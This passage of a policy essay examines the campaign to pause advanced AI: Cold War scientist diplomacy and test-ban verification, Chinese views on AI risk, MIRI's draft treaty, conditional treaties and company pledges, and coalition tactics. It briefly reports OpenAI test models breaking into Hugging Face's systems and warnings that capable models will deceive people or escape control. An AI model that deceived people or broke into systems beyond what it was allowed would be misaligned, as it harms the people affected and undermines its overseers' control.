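They could do so because Gorbachev had already relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections. Suleimenov was an insider who led the Kazakh writers' union and had won a seat in parliament. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, quietly supported the campaign, and even the Soviet Peace Committee took part in some of its events. The movement also had a local grievance, because people near the site believed the tests were making them ill. "For too long we have been fighting for peace in the world," Suleimenov said in Moscow News' *Semipalatinsk-Nevada* (1989). Unlike the official peace campaigns, which had directed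 their anger abroad, his movement opposed a site at home.

### Scientists with access to the leadership

Before protest was possible in the Soviet Union, foreigners could reach its leaders through Soviet scientists. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines whether the conferences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles.

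American scientists thought such defences were dangerous for two reasons. A country facing them would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the enemy's surviving missiles. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of this argument, but informal meetings with the Americans made him more sympathetic later that year. Scientists in his position could speak to Brezhnev and the other leaders who eventually approved the treaty.

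Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then persuaded the government. She thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had decided missile defence would not work, and so had little to lose by giving it up. She also chose Pugwash as a likely success, so it indicates what such meetings can achieve at their best rather than what they usually achieve.

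The Soviet government had hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and it monitored its own delegation. This may have helped the Americans, since the officials monitoring the discussions also heard their arguments. It was hard to get officials to listen, because the authorities in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of a history of these contacts.

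### Seismographs before a treaty

In 1986, American and Soviet scientists built part of a verification system before their governments had agreed on anything to verify. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan refused to join him, citing doubts about verification. Distant seismic stations could easily detect a large underground explosion, but sceptics said the Soviet Union might muffle a small one by setting it off in a huge cavern. Stations near a test site can pick up high-frequency vibrations that fade over long distances, and these help distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake.

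At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up monitoring stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, got the government's approval within a week. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and by the end of August the scientists had three stations about 200 kilometres from Semipalatinsk. Cochran gives a first-hand account in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*.

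*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. The Communist Party's leaders still approved it in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), which also told the propaganda department to arrange television coverage and an interview in the newspaper Pravda. To satisfy the military, the scientists agreed to turn off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed. Testing resumed in February 1987. A few days before each test, an officer flew to each station to seal the equipment, and an official came back the day after the test to let the scientists restart it. Delays in getting the teams back kept the stations off about half the time.

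The shutdowns were less damaging than they sound. The scientists wanted to show that they could catch secret tests under a ban, and they knew from each shutdown that an announced test was coming. While the stations were running, the scientists measured the background noise, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect, and recorded earthquakes and American tests in Nevada.

The Nevada recordings helped with another dispute. Both countries had promised to keep their tests below 150 kilotons, and Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the US government had estimated the size of Soviet tests with a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the vibrations. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The rock under Kazakhstan also carries vibrations well, so Soviet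 tests looked larger than they were. Washington knew the true size of the Nevada tests, so the strength of their vibrations in Kazakhstan helped show how large a correction the formula needed.

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic impact on the House. All three took part in these exchanges, so they may overrate their effect. Winning over the Senate took another six years, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed.

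The Reagan administration limited Soviet seismologists' visits to seven days unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. They could not work at the Nevada stations until about two years after the project began. Van der Vink and Paine (Paine worked for the NRDC) conclude that the main obstacle to a test ban was the US government's wish to keep testing, not verification. Better instruments won't change the position of a government that is using verification as an excuse, but they can make the excuse harder to defend to voters. In this way, the American public's freedom helped Gorbachev make his case.

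The Soviet Union also gave up less testing under his moratorium than it seemed to. Despite the 19-month halt, it carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, compared with 62 by the United States.

Later visits corrected exaggerated fears. The Pentagon had published a drawing of a Soviet site at Sary Shagan firing a laser beam into the sky. In 1987 Velikhov suggested letting Americans visit, but Party officials refused after their staff warned that visitors would realise how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took a group there in 1989, they found only weak lasers and a primitive computer. A government that hides its weakness can make its rival race against a programme that hardly exists, and this could easily happen with AI.

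### Chinese opinion on AI risk

Even if China allowed marches against AI, they might draw few people. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reported that a University College London survey found attitudes there "strikingly positive", with fewer than one in ten people worried that AI would destroy jobs.

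Few surveys cover catastrophic risk. Soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, a Beijing research group surveyed 566 people online for *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023). About 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, and about 6% supported pausing all research on large models. But 91% wanted every large model used in social services to have a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework. Since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models", the sample was probably better informed than the general public.

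In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, which train much of China's elite. About 35% said they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in work on large-scale AI systems, and 43% said they would not. American polls a year earlier found 51% to 61% support for similar proposals. 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed.

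However, about 85% of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61% disagreed with the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, as Americans did in a similar poll. But when they chose the AI risk that worried them most, existential risk came second, behind surveillance and loss of privacy.

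These answers may not be entirely frank. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Corvino and Li note that support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's position. People's fears also depend on what they hear. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) asks how willing the Chinese state is to share a gloomy view of such dangers with its public.

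### What Chinese scientists and officials say

Some prominent Chinese scientists are much more worried than the students. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Andrew Yao, a leader of the AI safety institute China founded in 2025, has warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Zeng Yi, another of its leaders, signed the 2023 pause letter and told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction and that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. MIRI wants an international agreement and was looking for encouraging remarks, so its collection doesn't show how common these views are.

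The state lets people hear some of this. China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (February 2026) carried a conversation between Zeng and a commentator for the Communist Party's main newspaper. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and it does not limit how capable a model may be.

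Xi has taken a similar position. In Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen he asked Trump to help keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no mechanism for doing so. Xi spoke of "security risks" in Xinhua's English wording, which Rediff (2026) used. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may be thinking of censorship or cyberattacks as well as AI escaping human control.

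China gives up little by making these statements. If it is behind in AI, it gains from anything that slows the leader, much as the Soviet Union would have gained from a freeze in the late 1970s. Xi may also mean what he says, because a government so concerned with control has reason to fear AI it can't control.

Ordinary citizens have few ways to push him further. Demonstrations need police permission, civil society groups generally have to register with the state, and foreign organisations have to register with the police. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia in mid-2026.

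### Ways to reach Beijing

A Chinese version of the Kazakh movement looks unlikely for now. Foreigners who tried to start one could endanger local supporters and make concern about AI look like foreign interference. Complaints about concrete harms might reach officials without a movement, but few Chinese people seem worried about their jobs, and the state is unlikely to welcome complaints about surveillance.

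Scientists are the most promising channel. Yao and Zeng hold official positions, as Velikhov did, and can make arguments that the leadership might reject if they came from an American. But Velikhov was helping a leader who had already stopped testing, while Xi has asked for coordination and human control, not a halt.

Joint technical work could reassure both governments. The seismographs worked because they revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. In an AI equivalent, Chinese and American researchers might try to measure how much computing power a volunteer data centre uses for training, without seeing the model. This would be harder than detecting explosions, because a training run produces no seismic waves and can look like other computing. American chip controls and visa rules could also hinder this work.

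Negotiating with a closed political system is easier in one way, because there are fewer people to persuade. Gorbachev could overrule his generals, while an American president needs 67 senators to approve a treaty. If Xi decided that limits served China, no Chinese AI company could easily stop him. But he could also change his mind without fear of losing an election, so inspectors would have to help hold China to the limits, as voters can in the United States.

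It will be hard to tell whether scientists are influencing Xi. Historians can trace Velikhov's struggle with the military because a Soviet official's papers ended up in a California archive, but nobody can expect to read the Chinese equivalent soon. The best available evidence would be a decision that some powerful Chinese institution disliked, such as letting foreign researchers install measuring equipment in a data centre or holding back a Chinese model as unsafe. An offer to accept a ceiling that would stop Chinese companies before they caught up would be even stronger evidence.

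## What the movement asks for: unilateral, conditional or by treaty

A treaty limiting AI could remove far more of the danger than stopping American AI companies alone, but unlike a unilateral stop, it would need Xi's consent and 67 votes in the US Senate. The movement's organisations have taken different positions between these two, and some have changed theirs.

| Demand | Effect on the risk | Effect on negotiations |
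|---|---|---|
| One country or company halts alone | Removes its own share of the danger until a rival catches up | Gives away something it could have traded |
| A company promises to stop if its rivals do | None until the rivals agree | Shows each company that the others might stop |
| A treaty bans superintelligence | The largest, if inspectors can catch cheats | Hardest to get approved in both countries |
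| A treaty takes effect at a danger threshold | None until someone declares that AI has reached it | Easier to sign, because nobody has to stop yet |
| Companies must publish their safety practices | Small | Gives governments information they would need for later limits |

Senator Sanders's bill is the clearest unilateral demand in American politics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it would bar AI models that exceed human capabilities. It would bind American companies even if Chinese companies kept developing them. PauseAI rules out this kind of demand and says it wants a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause".

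A unilateral halt could still help later negotiations if a government learned from it how to supervise one. Officials who had learned to check OpenAI's data centres would know more about what to ask for in a Chinese one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, set out four ways for the US government to slow its own companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the government could impose this ban with almost no preparation, and that similar methods are promising for international limits.

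Transparency rules are at the other end of the scale, since they require little of companies and don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that transparency legislation was "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). California and New York have already passed such rules, and no company has had to stop building anything as a result.

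### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which four MIRI researchers published in November. MIRI released a summary of it in May 2026. The agreement would forbid countries from building superintelligence or letting anyone else build it on their territory. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

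Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will fit that definition, so the draft limits the amount of calculation used in training. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer does. No country could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

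Outside monitored data centres, nobody could run a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s do 10²² operations in about a week, so a secret run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would take about two years. Someone who linked 100 such clusters without losing any speed would need only a week and about $50 million of chips. The rules would forbid linking them, and slow connections would waste much of the chips' speed. Better methods of spreading training over many sites would make it more practical, so the draft bans research into such methods.

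It also restricts research that reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, when they would be policing ordinary computers. The restrictions would also cover work on faster AI chips for a similar reason, but research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

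The United States and China would join first and form an executive council, in which each could veto any decision. The technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Other countries would join later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

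Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it under monitoring in a declared facility. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they were. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because chips that outsiders can check remotely might take another two to five years to develop. Before a run that needed permission, the developer would show inspectors its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing.

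Countries could also request inspections at short notice, but the council would have to approve them by consensus, so a superpower under suspicion could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

Enforcing the research ban would mean interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. It may have become less feasible since they wrote. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. To find research done by AI, inspectors would have to examine what existing models are working on, as well as interviewing and tracking scientists.

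Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities involved, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit other damage and stop once the work had stopped. A member could leave with a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

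These measures are meant to gain more time than a smaller agreement would. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. They expect the halt to last much longer, potentially decades, because researchers may need that long to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

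The length and strictness of the halt also make it hard to get approved. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, cost the industry money and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's medium-sized training run, and it is hard to imagine Trump accepting that. The clause on military force lets opponents easily describe the whole proposal as a plan to bomb data centres.

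Another objection comes from people who take the danger seriously. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that international restraint can concentrate power and unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race would concentrate power more, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the agreement would create powerful inspectors and research police to prevent something that was not imminent.

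MIRI's May 2026 summary kept the same limits. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings that July, they repeated that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. One such advance may be happening faster than the draft assumed. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the computation needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched a year later by one trained within the 10²⁴ ceiling.

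The institute does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommended against starting with steps that leave AI research running. The May summary, however, describes a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles part of the second step, but neither government has agreed to announce its training runs.

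### A treaty with a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it described in TIME shortly after Trump's election in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. No training would have to stop when the treaty was signed. The idea builds on a paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who recommended commitments that take effect if AI shows certain dangerous capabilities.

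Public AI safety institutes in countries such as Britain, the United States and China would decide when AI had come too close. After that, people could still use existing models, and companies could still build AI for single tasks such as climate modelling. A company could also train a more general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. The proposal gives that figure, one chance in 50,000, as the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

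A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing such a treaty, because it expects never to have to stop, while a government that fears the danger gets a commitment before the crisis. In the terms of Putnam's two-level game, the treaty falls within more governments' range of acceptable agreements than an immediate halt does.

It is hard to tell when the condition has been met. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI escaping control. If a regulator demanded proof today that the risk was no higher than 0.002%, the requirement would in practice ban the model. Accepting a company's guess instead would leave the condition with no effect.

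In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the incident shows how governments might disagree about when to stop. One government could say it was reason to stop, and another could say it was a security failure that engineers had since repaired. The leading country would have the most to lose by stopping, and its own safety institute would help decide.

Scher and colleagues object to any waiting. Researchers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a treaty that waits for warning signs may act too late. By then there would also be more chips in more places for inspectors to find. The TIME article itself warns that after a breakthrough, a few months of training might produce AI with human-like abilities. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to find and register the chips. A conditional treaty would therefore need inspectors in the data centres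 well before anyone invoked the condition, which would remove part of its political advantage over a ban.

### Conditional promises by companies

Stop the AI Race has similarly asked companies to stop on a condition, but the condition is that their rivals stop too, rather than that AI has reached some level of danger. This answers the usual excuse for racing, that a company that stops alone merely falls behind, so a chief executive who sincerely gives that excuse has little reason to refuse.

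Anthropic has moved from unilateral promises towards this position. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticised it for this in November. On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. It warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

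The company also promised research on how to make a pause work. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes its plan to help build systems that would let developers verify that others had "actually stopped or slowed". The Internet Governance Project rejected the reason for pausing. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the project's own research, which disputes that self-improving AI will become autonomous and all-powerful.

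*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing AI voluntarily, before the government got involved.

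The replies became more favorable in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. To Vima reported that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Four days after he announced his departure, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of its publication.

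Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to bring in authoritarian ones. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also agreed. Trump dismissed the concerns, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

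Amodei asks for less than Stop the AI Race does. He wants companies to slow down, not stop, and his plan starts with democratic countries rather than with every major company in the world. Anthropic also argued in 2026 for tighter export controls to protect the American lead in computing power, and thinks this lead would make it easier to engage China on safety. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown on these terms was meant to keep China behind.

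### Making a conditional promise credible

A company that expects at least one rival to refuse gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does. Suppose there are eight major companies and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all eight agree is only 43%, but the chance that at least seven agree is 81%. A company that really wanted a pause might therefore promise to stop even if one other company refused, although a single holdout with enough chips could make the pause pointless.

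If eight companies each promise to stop once the others have stopped, all eight can keep their promises without any of them stopping. They would need a common date, for example an agreement to halt training on 1 March if all eight have signed by 1 February. They would also have to say which companies count as major, what work has to stop, how long the pause lasts and what would let a company resume.

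The other companies then have to believe the promise. Anthropic's reversal in February showed that a company can drop a commitment that exists only in its own policy. A binding contract would be harder to drop, especially if a company that broke it had to pay a large sum. The house buyer in Schelling's example commits himself in a similar way, by betting that he won't pay more than a set price. Companies might need the government's permission for such a contract, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

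Outside evaluators could make a company's promise to pause easier to check. If they already had the same access as employees, they could report whether the company had stopped training its next model. This differs from testing whether a finished model is safe, and evaluators would need to see how the company uses its chips as well as its models. A company that gave them this access now, before any rival had agreed to pause, would give better evidence of its intentions than by publishing another essay.

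American law could bind American companies without relying on their promises, but neither it nor even a perfect agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would bind DeepSeek or the other Chinese developers. Stop the AI Race turned to this problem in November, when it called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty.

### Fixed demands and changing policy

In September 2025 Leicht argued that a mass movement is badly suited to AI policy because the useful policies keep changing. They depend, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on whether progress comes from training larger models or from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A small group of experts can revise its proposals as the facts change, but people who have marched for a particular demand may see a revision as a betrayal, and the movement may split over it.

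Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy. The UK Independence Party's poor results after the referendum suggest that this support did not transfer easily to other causes. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI has no such measure. Leicht points out that keeping an advanced model inside the company that built it can look like a victory but leave the danger in place or make it worse.

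Da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement needs a fixed demand, but they think it can still be useful when policies change. They describe PauseAI's proposed pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and they would back a better one if it appeared. They argue that supporters can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options", but that once organised, those supporters would help any serious safety policy because politicians would know that voters cared. PauseAI leaves most of the policy drafting to groups such as MIRI and ControlAI.

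A limit based on GPT-4 is a good test of this disagreement. The open letter of March 2023 set its limit at GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose campaigners had turned this into a permanent demand for a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed it, so any government that adopted the ceiling would have had to decide what to do about them.

The ceiling would also have become too high. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ would have in 2023. A company could obey the limit and still build a model far more capable than the campaigners meant to allow. OpenAI's o-series models weakened the ceiling in another way, because they improved partly by calculating for longer before answering, which a training ceiling doesn't restrict. Leicht is therefore right about numerical limits.

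PauseAI's own demand has aged better because it contains no number. It calls for a halt to the development of more capable AI, whatever level AI has reached, so supporters never have to learn a new slogan. But a pause today would provide less safety than one in 2023, because it would leave models that can hack companies and do AI research, whereas the most capable model then was GPT-4. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. A movement that had only asked for a pause might not notice that it needed to ask for more.

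MIRI's draft suggests keeping the ban on superintelligence fixed while the technical body adjusts the limits on chips and training. But that body would exist only after governments had signed. Until then, a politician can answer a march for a pause with a weaker law and claim to have listened. Leicht thinks this is likely, because many policies that do little about the danger still satisfy people who want AI regulation.

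One small piece of evidence supports PauseAI's view. After its conference in the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, who helped to lead the parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to put conditional restrictions on companies' development of AI beyond certain levels of capability. This is closer to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty than to a pause, so a meeting called to support one policy prompted a politician to propose another. However, the report comes from PauseAI, and the suggestion has not become a rule.

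If campaigners said in advance what a law must achieve, supporters could judge such proposals without following every change in the technology. They might ask whether the law would stop a company from training a more capable model next year, and whether anyone outside the company could check. The White House accord of September 2026 fails the first requirement because its audits and board reviews do not restrict what companies may build. Benifei's idea could meet both, depending on where the EU set the threshold and who did the testing.

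## Broad coalitions, radical wings and relations with AI companies

People who fear extinction can judge a new AI law by whether it stops companies from training more capable models. Many of the people who march with them would judge it differently. An illustrator might ask whether companies have to pay for the pictures they train on, and a parent might ask whether chatbots are safe for children. Allies like these make a movement bigger, but politicians could give them what they want without reducing the existential risk.

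### The London coalition

PauseAI tried to bring such people together in London on 28 February 2026 with an invitation to the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". Its main partner, Pull the Plug, was only a few months old. According to Transformer, the group's founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

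The groups marched with one shared demand, that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI's press release (2026) called this a first step towards binding international regulation. The speeches ranged more widely. An academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk, but an attendee who commented on da Rui and Fournes's article complained that one PauseAI speaker had not mentioned it.

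Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British chapter, considers the march a success because it united two camps that had long been hostile to each other. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, he says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers. A commenter pointed out that, if so, only about 150 of the 300 marchers had come to call for a pause.

The mixture attracted some people and put others off. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who marched as a mother and a creative worker was happy to ask for a pause. Another marcher, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, disliked the "doomer" speeches and thought they hyped the technology. In San Francisco that July, by contrast, the extinction campaigners' narrow demand was the attraction. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praises the conditional promise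 the organisers wanted from company heads and says he would have skipped a march about AI being bad in general.

### What the allies want

A pause would help some of these allies more than others. People who expect future models to take their jobs have a direct interest in stopping those models. Illustrators have less to gain, because the models that compete with them already exist. A government could restrict chatbots for children, support workers who lose their jobs and make companies pay artists without slowing the training of more powerful AI. The United States and China are unlikely to put such measures in a treaty, since each can adopt them without the other.

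Opponents of data centres have aims closer to those of the extinction campaigners, because a limit on training has to limit the computing power that data centres supply. But a company that can't build in one town may build in another, or abroad. Neighbours who object to the noise and water use may also drop their objections once the company fixes those problems.

Extra marchers don't necessarily weaken the demand for a pause. If 150 people march for a pause and another 150 join over other grievances, a politician who satisfies the second group still faces the first. A broad coalition does harm if the newcomers change what the movement asks for or keep away people who would have come for the pause.

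### One broad movement or several narrow ones

The argument for a broad coalition starts from the fact that few people will march about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who argues that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. Customers, workers, investors and voters can hurt a company in ways that researchers can't. The movement also lacks many of the people most worried about AI. The 2025 Seismic survey found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 were mostly men and nearly all white.

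Supporters of this approach think that everyday worries about AI can lead people to worry about existential risk. Someone who has watched a company replace half an office's staff with software may find it easier to imagine people losing control of AI altogether. PauseAI is trying this approach with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". In France, it held simultaneous demonstrations, recruited six partner organisations and got supporters to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These figures don't show whether people who joined because they were worried about their jobs went on to care about extinction.

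Leicht instead expects other causes to influence the campaign against extinction risk. Extinction campaigners need simple, popular messages to draw people to marches, so they borrow from anger at technology companies, environmental worries and fear of inequality. These causes are easier to understand than extinction, and it is easier to see whether a campaign for them is succeeding. When the leaders struggle to tell supporters what to do next about extinction, the other causes can take over.

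Leicht would prefer separate organisations that each speak for one group about one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by supporting laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers or artists. They could support the same bill when their interests coincide, and an embarrassing mistake by one would do less damage to the rest. In July 2025, very different groups joined to stop a ban on state AI laws in the Senate, which shows that such alliances can work on a single issue. But a treaty limiting superintelligence is not the main concern of artists or parents, so under Leicht's plan the movement for one might remain small.

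To guard against drift, PauseAI has its national chapters sign a charter and a code of conduct, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Miller thinks the name itself helps, because a group called PauseAI would find it awkward to stop asking for a pause. As an example of the network catching a bad idea, one volunteer recalled that when a chapter suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a member with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies might use them for the equivalent of greenwashing.

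PauseAI can't control its partners with such rules. By the end of 2026 the two London groups were marching on different days, and Pull the Plug was concentrating on regulation and data centres. PauseAI has kept its own aims while working in the coalition, but it hasn't persuaded Pull the Plug to adopt them. The two look rather like the separate groups Leicht recommends, except that both still have broad aims.

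### Experiments on radical wings

A movement can also be broad in its tactics. Da Rui and Fournes use the strategist Bill Moyer's scheme, in which successful movements need ordinary citizens who share the concern, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They see PauseAI, which holds lawful protests and forbids civil disobedience, as an organiser.

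Stop AI began as a reaction to that rule. According to Morgan (2026), its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and both wanted to take direct action. Members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and sometimes chained them shut. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at an event and handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to appear at their trial. By then the group was arguing about its message. A new leader thought that talk of extinction made people shut down, and Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting.

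A radical wing like this might make groups such as PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole movement look dangerous. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. All participants read that the second group held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms. Some read that the first group was peaceful too, while others read that its members blocked traffic and poured animal blood over meat trucks, and that some of them advocated violence against farmers.

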